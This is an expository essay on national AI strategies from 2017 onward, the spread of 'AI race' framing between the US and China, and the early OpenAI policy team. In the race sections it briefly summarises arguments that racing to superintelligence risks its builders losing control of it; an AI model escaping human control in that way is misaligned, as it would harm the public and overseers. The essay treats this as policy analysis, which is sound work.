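Canada's strategy began as an item in the federal budget. In the Government of Canada's press release *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the finance department announced C$125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The finance minister, Bill Morneau, spoke that day at the opening of the Vector Institute, a new AI research centre in Toronto. The sum was modest for that budget, which also included C$950 million for "superclusters", regional groups of companies and universities, according to *Budget 2017 Innovation Measures*, a table by the trade publication Research Money.

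The government argued in its budget, and the OECD entry on the strategy repeats, that Canadian universities had made the country a leader in deep learning, that other countries wanted its researchers, and that "activity needs to remain in Canada" if Canadians were to benefit. The government chose CIFAR, which had funded AI research since 1983, to develop and lead the strategy. CIFAR's web page *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* listed four goals. The first two were more outstanding researchers and skilled graduates, and connected centres of excellence. Another was international "thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI.

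About C$86.5 million, or 69% of the money, was for research chairs at three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and Vector in Toronto. A chair gave a researcher five years of funding, much of which paid for graduate students. The arrangement put scientists close to both the giving and the receiving of the money. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, for example, co-directed a CIFAR research programme and later held one of the chairs.

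Canada's strategy had no plan for regulation. CIFAR dealt with risk through an AI & Society programme of workshops and policy discussions, which had held 22 events by March 2021. According to ISED, 93% of the strategy's money went straight to the three institutes. CIFAR kept the other 7%, which covered administration and coordination as well as the AI & Society programme, the ethical and legal part of the strategy.

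### China

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Within two weeks DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published the plan in English as *Full Translation* (2017). The plan is best known for its goals that China's AI industry would draw level with its competitors by 2020, and that China would lead the world in some fields by 2025 and be the main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

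USITO's *State Council Releases AI Development Plan*, a note from an association of American technology companies in China, reports that officials also wanted the plan to make up for shortcomings in basic algorithms, high-end semiconductors, key equipment and skilled people. The State Council left the detail to ministries, and several more plans followed. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) covers one of them, the industry ministry's three-year plan, which had concrete measures for progress up to 2020. The AI Index could find no overall budget.

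China's leaders wrote more about law than most governments did that year. They planned the first regulations and ethical norms for some areas by 2020, and an initial system of AI laws and safety assessment by 2025. The AI Index lists ethical norms among the contents of the Chinese plan, but Radu names China and the United States as the two countries in her sample of twelve that did not emphasise the design of ethical principles. These descriptions are compatible because the State Council included ethics in the plan but treated it as one part of state control over the technology, alongside law and security.

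According to Radu, existing ministries drove the work in China, Japan, France and the United States. Chinese companies were more visible after the plan was published. Baidu and Tencent, for example, joined academics in a coalition behind the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019.

### The United Kingdom

The British government began by asking for advice. In January 2017 it named AI as a major opportunity in a consultation paper on industrial strategy, and in March it announced an independent review. *Government urged to create dedicated AI programme for public sector* (Trendall, 2017) reported that the business secretary, Greg Clark, and the culture secretary, Karen Bradley, had commissioned it. The reviewers were Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech. In its press release, the UK government (2017) said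 the purpose was to work with industry "to stay ahead of the competition".

Hall and Pesenti made 18 recommendations in October 2017. The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) opens with access to data, which machine learning depends on. The first proposal was for "data trusts", agreed frameworks for organisations that hold data to share them securely with organisations that want to build AI. The reviewers also wanted publicly funded researchers to publish their data in machine-readable form. Other proposals covered skills and the use of AI in public services. On risk, they asked the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, to work out how organisations should explain decisions made with AI.

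Scientists could also reach the reviewers through the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which had published its own report on machine learning and passed them its findings. The society's *Response to 'Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017) welcomed the review, which matched several of the society's recommendations, including teaching digital skills at every level from school to the workplace.

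The Sector Deal of April 2018 was worth £950 million, according to the AI Index. Most of the new institutions were advisory or administrative, including an Office for AI shared between two departments, an AI Council, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. None of them could fine a company or stop it from doing something.

### France

The French prime minister commissioned a report from Cédric Villani, a prize-winning mathematician who had just become a member of parliament. Villani published it in March 2018, and President Macron immediately committed €1.5 billion up to 2022. The British government wrote a separate strategy document after its review, but in France people generally treat Villani's report as the strategy. Radu's quotations from "the French strategy" come from that report.

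Villani chose health, transport, the environment, and defence for public effort. He deliberately left out banking and insurance, where private firms were already investing and where he thought state involvement "would be undesirable". Yet he was more suspicious of large technology companies than the British reviewers were. He described digital markets as winner-takes-all, and he wanted public authorities to build shared data platforms in each sector before a dominant company captured the value. Radu reads this as a government imitating a private business model. It can equally be read as competition policy, since the platforms were meant to prevent a monopoly.

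Villani wrote that ethical thinking was "lagging behind practice" and that the public would not accept AI without it. He proposed an international group of experts on the subject, a shared centre of about 30 specialists to help ministries, and a European agency modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. The French strategy was one of only three in Radu's sample, with China's and the United States', to refer to military interests. Inria, the national computer science institute, took on the coordination.

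### The European Union and the United States

Faveri and Bhasin class the EU's strategy as regional rather than national, along with those of the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. The European Commission published its first strategy in April 2018 and followed it in December with a Coordinated Plan agreed with the member states, Norway and Switzerland. The plan provided for spending at least €1 billion a year on AI research and emphasised public-private partnerships, shared European stores of data, and ethical principles. The Commission relied on 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society for the principles, which they set out in ethics guidelines in 2019.

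European institutions were also the most willing to discuss binding rules. In 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking for civil law rules on robotics. The resolution had no legal force, but it put liability for robots on the Commission's agenda before most member states had an AI strategy.

The American order of February 2019 had five themes: investment in research, wider access to federal resources, technical standards for safe testing and use, an "AI-ready" workforce, and work with other countries in ways that promoted American leadership. The White House gave no figure for funding, and it did not publish a total for federal spending on AI research outside defence until September, so nobody could tell in February whether the order meant an increase.

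### The money

The AI Index converted the sums at the exchange rates of December 2020.

| Country | Amount | In US dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$125 million | 97 million | Five years from 2017 |
| United Kingdom | £950 million | 1.3 billion | Not given |
| France | €1.5 billion | 1.8 billion | Up to 2022 |
| Germany | €3 billion | 3.6 billion | Up to 2025 |
| India | 7,000 crore rupees | 949 million | Not given |
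| South Korea | 2.2 trillion won | 2 billion | Not given |
| Estonia | €10 million | 12 million | Up to 2021 |
| China, Japan, Russia, United States | None stated | – | – |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking governments, because the periods differ and a headline sum can mix new money with old. The four governments with no stated figure include the two with the most AI research, which were certainly spending on it through other budgets. The first strategy, Canada's, was small compared with Germany's, which came a year and a half later with a government pledge 37 times as large.

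### Who wrote them

Governments disclosed little about how they wrote their strategies. Radu found that the documents she studied lacked specific details about the drafting, so most of what is known is about the people in charge.

Many of the people who worked on the early strategies came from business. Pesenti co-wrote the British review while he ran an AI company. Radu lists him under Facebook, which he joined a few months later. In Finland, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former head of Nokia, worked with the drafting team and later chaired the EU's expert group. South Korea's government created a presidential committee on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", with 25 members from the private sector and five officials, and appointed a start-up founder and investor as chair. Researchers were prominent in Canada (the leaders of CIFAR), France (Villani) and Britain (Hall).

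The same groups then supervised the results. Most countries in Radu's sample planned an AI council or data committee to oversee the adoption of AI, and industry generally held at least a third of the seats. Campaign groups and civil rights organisations had fewer seats, and Radu gives Britain and Canada as examples. Strategies rarely mentioned consulting the people on whom companies and public offices would use AI, though Finland's did.

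Governments had decent reasons to ask companies, which employed many of the people who understood the technology. A government that wanted firms to adopt AI also had to know what was stopping them. The problem was what governments asked. Ministers in Britain asked how to grow an industry, and ministers in Canada asked how to keep researchers from leaving. Reviewers from industry and research were well qualified to answer, but nobody asked them, as a main task, which uses of AI a government should prevent. The absence of rules in their answers is therefore weak evidence that companies blocked rules, and better evidence that governments had already decided AI was an economic matter.

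### What the strategies have in common

Two studies compare the documents in a systematic way, and they differ in method.

Radu closely read twelve strategies, from Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. She chose them from a list of strategies released by February 2019, keeping those that were devoted to AI alone and available in English. Her main finding was that governments preferred ethics to rules. Ten of the twelve strategies emphasised ethical principles, while the few references to regulation were often about removing obstacles. South Korea's drafters, for instance, called on policymakers to "remove regulatory obstacles to innovation".

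She also found that governments gave themselves large roles without explaining how they would perform them. Germany's was to secure "technological sovereignty", South Korea's was to correct market failures for the most vulnerable, and the Emirates' was to be the first buyer of advanced systems. She calls this vagueness "functional indetermination", meaning that nobody fixed which tasks belonged to the state and which to companies. She thinks it was deliberate because it kept everyone's options open while the technology was uncertain. It also meant that when something went wrong, no one could say which body should have prevented it.

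Faveri and Bhasin covered more documents in less depth. They found 95 strategies, removed those they could not obtain and those not in English, and coded 74, counting updated versions as separate strategies. They read each text for goals, approaches (the means of reaching the goals) and principles, and scored each theme 1 if it was present and 0 if it was absent.

| Theme | Strategies out of 74 |
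|---|---|
| Support for national AI research (approach) | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI (principle) | 68 |
| Building national capacity (goal) | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader (goal) | 59 |
| Human rights (goal) | 23 |
| National security (goal) | 15 |
| Legislation and regulation (approach) | Fewer than 30 |
| Public consultation (approach) | Fewer than 30 |

They conclude that research funding and a commitment to ethics have become standard in any credible strategy, while human rights, inclusion and public participation remain optional.

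A strategy can be coded 1 for a single sentence or for a long chapter with a budget, so the count of 71 out of 74 shows that almost every government mentioned support for research, but not how much it gave. The count of 23 covers only strategies that made human rights part of their goals. Faveri and Bhasin code rights as a principle separately, so the other 51 did not necessarily ignore rights.

Their sample also leans towards countries that publish in English. They say they excluded 11 non-English strategies, but their appendix marks 20 countries as having strategies in other languages. These include Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay, so much of Latin America is missing.

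The larger problem for the 2010s is that only 35 of the 74 strategies appeared by the end of 2020, 18 of them in 2019 alone. The totals therefore cover a period that includes ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act. Faveri and Bhasin also argue that strategies grew more alike, especially after 2020. They measured this by counting how often each theme appeared each year, and they admit that years with many strategies distort the count. Percentages would have been no more reliable, because there were only three documents in 2017 and five in 2018.

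In 2020, Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, and a centre at Stanford reviewed how the early strategies of 30 states and two regional strategies dealt with human rights. The AI Index reproduced the results. The right to privacy appeared in 15 strategies and equality or non-discrimination in 12. The right to an effective remedy, which people need to challenge a decision, appeared in only four, those of Australia, Denmark, Malta and the Netherlands. The reviewers also said that few governments assessed how any particular AI system affected rights, though governments were specific about competitiveness.

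All three studies indicate that the first strategies were industrial and research policies with a section on ethics. Their agreement is stronger evidence than any single count because the teams used different samples and methods. But they could examine only what governments chose to publish. Radu notes that at least 75 countries were using AI for surveillance by 2019, though surveillance hardly features in the strategies. A government could have set out a detailed policy on AI in policing or war in other documents, some of them secret.

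### What the early strategies delivered

Few governments set targets that an outsider could check. China's did, and by 2020, its first target date, the evidence of progress was mixed. The AI Index (2021) reported that Chinese researchers had overtaken Americans in their share of citations to AI journal articles, while American papers at AI conferences remained more numerous and more cited. But citations are a poor measure of the State Council's target, which was about industry.

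Canada offers the best evidence, because the law requires an official evaluation every five years. ISED evaluated its funding of CIFAR up to March 2021, using CIFAR's data, 31 interviews, case studies and a survey with a 30% response rate. By that date there were 105 active chairs against a target of 85. Slightly more than half of the holders were new recruits, and the programme had helped to keep the rest. Institute members supervised 1,431 students and postdoctoral researchers, up from 504 three years before.

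Some of the targets were too easy to be meaningful. The institutes and CIFAR had 202 partnerships in the last year against a target of 46, but they had already passed that number in the first year, with 52. Chairs took part in 118 international policy consultations against a target of five.

It is harder to tell how much of the growth would have happened anyway. Enrolment in mathematics and computing at Canadian universities doubled in the ten years to 2018–19, mostly before the strategy existed. Of the chairs who answered the survey and worked in Canada, 84% also had money from the federal research councils. The evaluators acknowledged that they could not easily isolate the effect of the federal money, that many interviewees benefited from the programme, and that some of CIFAR's self-reported figures were unreliable. The most persuasive finding is that three-quarters of the chairs surveyed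 had considered a similar job abroad. That doesn't prove they would have left, but it supports the budget's premise that Canada was competing for them.

Later results were weaker. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) cites a ranking by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, of the countries where the top 0.5% of AI researchers work. Canada had 10% of them in 2019, second only to the United States, but 3% in 2022, when it ranked sixth. The group is small, so its distribution can shift quickly, but this is a large fall. The evaluators say Canada kept adding researchers, but other countries added them faster. By 2024 only 4.7% of Canadian firms had adopted AI, which ranked the country 28th in the OECD, and American companies were the main buyers of Canadian AI inventions.

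Business adoption was not among the research programme's main goals, so it would be unfair to blame the programme for low adoption. But the 2017 budget had justified the spending by the benefits of keeping AI activity in the country. Canada's government got the researchers and students it paid for, while a good part of the commercial return went elsewhere. In 2021 it committed a further C$443.8 million over ten years, and this time made commercialisation one of the strategy's three pillars.

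## The idea of an AI race between nations

Most national AI strategies make leadership in AI a goal. Many of the governments behind them wanted good laboratories and profitable companies, which several countries can have at once. Some politicians and writers went further and described AI as a contest that one nation or company wins at the expense of the others. This race framing took hold between 2016 and 2018, and American politicians now routinely use it to argue against regulating AI.

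### Competition, race and arms race

In ordinary economic competition, German and Japanese carmakers can compete for the same buyers while both countries prosper and the buyers get better cars. In a race, the competitors cannot share the prize. The entry *AI race* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines a technology race by its "winner-take-all" structure, in which the first team to develop the technology gets all or most of the benefits. In an arms race, states compete for military superiority, and each builds weapons largely because its rival does.

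Writers on AI in the 2010s often mixed the three. The British investor Ian Hogarth coined the phrase "AI nationalism" in his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*. He used "arms race" mainly as a figure of speech, for competition in which the value of what a country creates depends partly on its strength relative to a rival. He also meant it literally for a smaller set of technologies, such as autonomous weapons and tools for cyberattack. The double meaning makes weak arguments look strong, because people can end up using a reasonable fear about weapons to justify a subsidy for medical imaging.

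Hogarth used "AI nationalism" for almost anything a state did to advance its own AI industry. *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024) narrows the term to policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, whether or not officials intend it. That definition excludes Canada's research chairs but includes American limits on chip sales to China.

### How the framing spread

AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol alarmed officials in South Korea and China. When South Korea's government expanded its post-AlphaGo investment plan in May 2018, it aimed to rank among the top four countries in AI by 2022, so it probably did not think the winner would take everything.

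According to Hogarth, sixty million people in China watched the match live. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford, followed the official reaction through Chinese documents, many of which he translated. His *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) reports that two professors who advised the State Council on its AI plan called the match a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. In April 2016, military scholars held a workshop on what the match meant for command in war. When AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, the government banned Chinese outlets from covering it.

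Comparing AlphaGo to Sputnik exaggerates its influence on China's AI policy. Local governments and companies in China were already planning for AI, and much of the State Council's plan came from older science programmes. Chinese officials were also following American policy. China's armed forces put more money into AI after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy in 2014, and Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped when the Obama White House published its first AI report in October 2016. Ding cites analysts who saw similarities between the State Council's plan and the Obama reports, but cautions that Americans may too readily assume that others react as they would.

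American commentators then took the Chinese plan of July 2017 as a challenge. That autumn Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company Alphabet urged the US government to answer it with a strategy of its own. One news site headlined its report "Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now". People in each country had now compared the other's progress to Sputnik. A National Security Council memo for President Trump, though about mobile networks, mentioned China winning the "algorithm battles".

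In September 2017 President Putin said of AI, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world" (quoted in Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 slides, *AGI*). He gave no evidence for this, but the sentence was useful to people who wanted their own governments to act. In 2024 the Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* quoted it to argue that Britain and the West had to lead.

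Hogarth predicted that machine learning would destabilise the international order through its effects on the economy, new kinds of warfare and faster science, and that governments would respond by protecting their "national champions". He listed nine things a state could do, from funding research, the most common, to nationalising AI companies, the rarest. He expected states to take drastic measures more often, and asked whether Britain should buy DeepMind back from Google.

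Some of this came true, but not always as he expected. He identified semiconductors as the weakest part of China's strategy, but his nine measures did not include restricting chip exports, which became the main American measure against China. He also predicted that Washington would not bring antitrust cases against Google and Amazon because it cared more about its position against China. He cited notes that Mark Zuckerberg had prepared for a Senate hearing, which warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. But the US government sued Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023.

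### What Ding found in China's plans

Ding confirmed part of the American interpretation. The Chinese government wanted to lead the world in AI and used the United States as its main point of comparison. To meet the government's 2020 target, the industry would have to grow tenfold in three years. Some officers in the People's Liberation Army thought AI would transform war.

He also corrected four beliefs about AI in China. China was not winning the race, and it had AI policies before the State Council's plan. Fifteen government offices shared the work of carrying out the plan, ministries fought over it, and companies and cities pursued their own interests, so the policy was not a single programme run from the top. Chinese scholars were discussing AI ethics and safety, though few took part in Western discussions of the subject.

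For the last of these, Ding estimated each country's share of the world's AI capability under four headings and took the average.

| Heading | Measures Ding used | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production, funding of some chip-makers | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | Number of experts, papers at a leading conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
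| Companies | Number of AI firms, investment in them | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

Some Chinese executives argued that data mattered most, so Ding calculated how much weight it would need for the two countries to score equally. He concluded that data would have to count for over four times as much as each of the other three headings. By his own figures, the weight would need to be slightly more than five times as much, because China led by 14.5 points on data and trailed by 76.1 points on the other three combined.

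The index is crude, as Ding admitted. He counted phones as a proxy for data because he could not find comparable figures, and he gave all four headings equal weight because he had no better rule. The index also covers only one point in time, while Chinese start-ups' share of the world's funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. It contradicted the claim that China was ahead in early 2018, but it did not rule out that China was in a race.

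Ding concluded that economic benefit was the main immediate reason for China's AI push, and most Chinese academic writing on military AI was speculative and drew on American projects. The American and Chinese industries were also linked by investment. American investors backed 20 deals with Chinese AI start-ups in 2017, up from five the year before, and a foreign company, Naspers, owned a third of Tencent.

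### The argument for racing

Supporters of an AI race argue that AI gives a lasting advantage to whoever leads, that other nations are trying to lead, and that safeguards slow the leader down. They conclude that a nation must move fast and regulate lightly. The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, wrote that the greatest risk of AI was China, rather than the West, winning global dominance.

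In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early case against thinking of AI development as a race between nations. They accepted that talk of a race reflected real changes, such as China's ambitions and the competition between laboratories for a few researchers. But they worried that both the talk and an actual race might reward people who cut corners on safety and governance, and make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that encouraged cooperation.

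**A lasting advantage.** As an extreme case, Hogarth imagined a country whose lead in AI let it build the first working fusion reactor. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reconstructs a stronger version of the argument, in which AI becomes so powerful that whoever controls it can overwhelm everyone else militarily. This would be most likely if AI helped to build better AI, because a small lead could then grow.

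No country held a lasting lead across AI in the 2010s. Ding found that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms from anywhere. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that countries were competing for researchers, customers and military uses, among other things, and that the leaders differed between these competitions and kept changing. For future systems, the main question is whether a lead would grow faster than rivals could copy it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that reaching superintelligence a week early would not give the United States supremacy if Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones, which remains an open question.

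Ulnicane and colleagues record that in 2018 the British prime minister, the French president and the European Commission all announced that they meant to lead in AI. But wanting to lead does not mean wanting to be the only leader. Around the time he announced his plan, President Macron also proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change.

China's aim of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation was harder to reconcile with other countries' ambitions. People who took the rivalry seriously argued that a prudent government could not rely on a competitor's restraint. The US National Security Commission on AI wrote in 2021, in a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes, that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". *Against racing to AGI* answers that racing may make sense if the opponent is certain to race, but that no one can be certain, and each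 side can influence the other's choice. China's response to the Third Offset supports the point about influence. If Chinese planners base their decisions on what Washington does, American officials who act on the belief that China is racing help to make that belief true.

Many people who feared a race agreed that safeguards take time, which tempts competitors to skip them. One of the 2017 Asilomar principles is that teams should cooperate "to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) explains the principle by pointing to the rewards for being first.

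But some rules slow AI development more than others. A ban on discriminatory hiring software does not slow the training of a larger model, while a long test before release might. China's government planned its first AI regulations and its bid for leadership in the same document, rather than treating law and speed as opposites. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the bargain that officials and companies offer as a "Regulation Sacrifice": the public accepts privacy and security risks for a time, and the winner later imposes rules from a position of strength. The public gets those rules only if the race ends.

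Even if all three claims are true, they do not imply that regulation should be light. A government could race by spending more on research, or by denying chips to its rival, and still keep its rules. Hogarth's list includes nationalisation, which is not a light-touch policy. The case for light regulation also assumes that losing the race is worse than an accident at home.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against a race between nations to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If superintelligence gave a decisive military advantage, rival states would have reason to attack a project before it finished. It would give such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its builders would be most likely to lose control of it. Because the reason for racing also makes racing dangerous, states would do better to hold back together, provided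 each could trust the others to do so.

This objection is much stronger against racing for superintelligence than against competing over translation software, where neither war nor loss of control is likely. Ulnicane and colleagues make a more modest objection to competition in ordinary industrial policy. They cite the economist Paul Krugman's 1994 essay, which called competitiveness "a dangerous obsession" that leads to bad policy, and warn that hyped technologies draw money and attention away from education and public health.

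Although Hogarth believed nations were competing over AI, he wanted it to become a global public good, run by something between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He thought it naive to expect this soon, and argued that in the meantime smaller countries needed strong AI industries to have a say.

### OpenAI's two testimonies

In November 2016, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman appeared before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz. In the written *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he said that the United States had "a lead, but hardly a monopoly, in AI". He mentioned South Korea's new fund and Chinese teams that had won an image-recognition contest. He argued that the most powerful economy would eventually have to be the most AI-driven one, so the United States "must lead the development and application of AI technologies".

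Brockman responded to this by asking for more public research money and early work on safety, not by arguing against rules. He wanted safety work to start early because engineers had added security to the internet as an afterthought, which was still causing problems. He also said countries should "compete on applications, but cooperate on open, basic research".

The *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, given to two House subcommittees in 2018, dealt mainly with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which his organization, OpenAI, defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Brockman warned that a military arms race would pressure developers to deploy AGI without properly checking its safety. The more adversarial the climate, he said, "the less likely we are to achieve a good outcome". He suggested that governments begin to cooperate by measuring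 AI progress, since their measurement teams would have good reason to talk to one another.

The two statements are consistent if applications and AGI are separate, with nations competing over the first and cooperating on the second. Brockman's own account makes that separation hard to believe. He told the House that one technique, the neural network, lay behind all the recent advances, and that harder tasks had led to more general systems. A country that led in applications would therefore be building much of what it needed for AGI. The separation also depended on laboratories publishing their basic research, and by 2018 OpenAI predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Members of Congress could cite OpenAI's "must lead" from one year or its plea for cooperation from another, and the first was much easier to turn into policy.

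### Race framing in 2025 and 2026

In the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between nations, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). One chief executive cautioned senators against adopting regulations that China had put in place. This argument is hard to reconcile with the view that regulation makes a country lose a race, because Chinese companies were subject to those rules. In late 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

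The Trump administration then made the framing official in July 2025, when it published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and then makes the claim about lasting advantage, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. In 2016 the White House had mentioned American leadership in AI as a reason the country could help coordinate research worldwide.

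The administration compared the AI race to the space race. The space race had a clear goal, landing on the Moon, but "global dominance" has no obvious point at which a government could declare victory and restore the rules it had set aside. Senator Cruz, announcing a hearing that year on "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

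The plan includes some safeguards, such as testing advanced models for national security risks, investing in biosecurity and closing gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment. A government can present these as defence against an enemy, so they fit easily into the idea of a race. The term "European-style" usually refers to protections for citizens against companies or their own government's software, which do not fit as easily.

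Many observers accept that nations are in an AI race. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside experts generally thought the Trump administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it, though the first expert it quoted worked at Wedbush Securities, an investment firm with a stake in AI spending.

In August 2026 Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The United States had already tried to slow China with chip controls. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the controls made AI development in China costlier and less certain, and Chinese developers adapted by using permitted chips, more efficient software and models that need less computing power.

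In September 2026 President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote the remark as part of the case they oppose. They count being overtaken by a rival among their three risks, along with war and losing control of AI. But they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. China's intentions could change quickly, but the case for safety work at home depends less on them, because a country that loses control of its own AI is in danger whether or not it was first.

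## What the policy team of an AI laboratory did

In the 2018 testimony in which he warned Congress about an arms race, Greg Brockman said OpenAI had "three main arms: capabilities, safety, and policy". The capabilities arm built AI systems, and the safety arm looked for ways to make very advanced systems do what their operators intend. The policy arm researched the social challenges of AGI and informed policymakers. Technology companies had employed lobbyists for decades, but it was unusual for an AI developer to treat policy research as one of its main activities.

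An AI laboratory's policy team consists of employees who study how AI affects society and inform or advise policymakers. They often advise their own managers as well.

### Policy teams, lobbyists and ethics boards

Government affairs staff represent a company's interests to officials and legislators, including by lobbying. OpenAI now has a department for this called Global Affairs. For a post dealing with Congress, OpenAI advertised for someone with at least eight years' experience of working with Republicans in the federal government. Another advertisement, *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs*, described a group that tracks proposed laws around the world, develops positions on them and coordinates campaigns. A policy researcher, by contrast, should be free to publish a finding that embarrasses the employer. If managers can prevent that, the job is closer to government affairs, whatever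 its title.

Product-policy staff decide what customers may do with a company's systems. On *Scaling Laws*, Lawfare's podcast about AI and law, OpenAI's product policy leader, Brian Fuller, discussed the difficulty of designing such rules. An ethics board, which often includes outside members, reviews a company's projects or advises its managers and does not normally brief legislators.

In a small organisation one person could do several of these jobs. Jack Clark joined OpenAI in 2016 to help with community outreach, policy, communications and strategy, according to Roush's *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company*. He was still "Strategy and Communications Director" when he testified to Congress in April 2018, so he was explaining AI to legislators while also responsible for OpenAI's public image. By June 2019 his title was Policy Director.

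### A journalist and an academic

Clark had a degree in English literature and came to OpenAI from Bloomberg News, where he had covered Google and AI. His editor there, writing years later in Entrepreneur, remembered telling him that the move was a terrible idea. OpenAI was then less than a year old, and few people had heard of it.

Miles Brundage followed in 2018. He had a doctorate from Arizona State University in the human and social dimensions of science and technology, had worked at the US Department of Energy, and came from a research post at Oxford. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* (2024), he recalled staying up all night to write about OpenAI's significance when its founders announced it in December 2015. He started as a research scientist on the policy team and later became head of policy research.

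Two of their colleagues, Amanda Askell and Michael Page, had attended a workshop that Brundage co-chaired at Oxford in February 2017. Both then worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that encourages people to use evidence to decide how to do the most good. Page was working at OpenAI a year later, and Askell a year after that. The laboratory was hiring from journalism, universities and philanthropy for work that other companies gave to lobbyists and former politicians.

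### Translating for officials

Clark called himself a translator in the 80,000 Hours interview, which took place on the day in February 2019 when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 and withheld the full version. Brundage and Askell produced many of the underlying ideas and sometimes presented them to officials, while Clark spent "maybe half my time" explaining technical trends to policymakers and others.

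Clark contrasted this with the usual arrangement, in which a company has a lobbyist or former politician in the capital and engineers at head office. The lobbyist does not know where the technology is heading, and the engineers do not know how governments make laws, so neither can tell the other much. Clark went to meetings prepared to discuss what the technology did and which areas it might affect over the next four to five years. He found that officials already thought about that period but rarely heard a coherent technical account of it.

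Much of the remaining work was writing. In his spare time Clark wrote a weekly newsletter, *Import AI*, which summarised new research. It had more than ten thousand readers by April 2018, according to a biography that the U.S. House of Representatives published with his testimony. His website later put the number at 70,000. Legislative staff in every country he had visited had told him they needed more to read about AI. He urged people who wanted to work in the field to start their own newsletters, partly because writing one would introduce them to the officials they hoped to work with.

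Clark also helped to run the AI Index, the Stanford compilation that later counted national strategies. He contributed to a study of AI led by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, and joined a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

More controversially, Clark wanted laboratories to talk to armed forces. In early 2019 employees at Google, Amazon and Microsoft were protesting against military and police uses of their companies' AI, and Clark worried that AI researchers were starting to treat the subject as taboo. He argued that if the United States and China one day built swarms of autonomous drones, researchers would want the builders to adopt certain safety measures, and officers who had never dealt with researchers might not listen. He accepted that such conversations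 could also pass dangerous information to the military. His position was awkward for an organisation that had warned Congress about a military arms race, but it is compatible with that warning if the conversations really are about safety.

A laboratory's policy team can help both the laboratory and the government by explaining AI to officials, but officials cannot easily tell what the team has left out. In 2018, Clark advised Congress not to depend on people like him.

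### The report on malicious use

The largest early research project the team joined was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018). Three of its 26 authors, Clark, Page and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI. Clark came third in the author list, which was ordered by contribution. Brundage was still at Oxford, and his co-leader, Shahar Avin, worked at a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks. Most of the rest worked at universities, and others came from think tanks, a cybersecurity company, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

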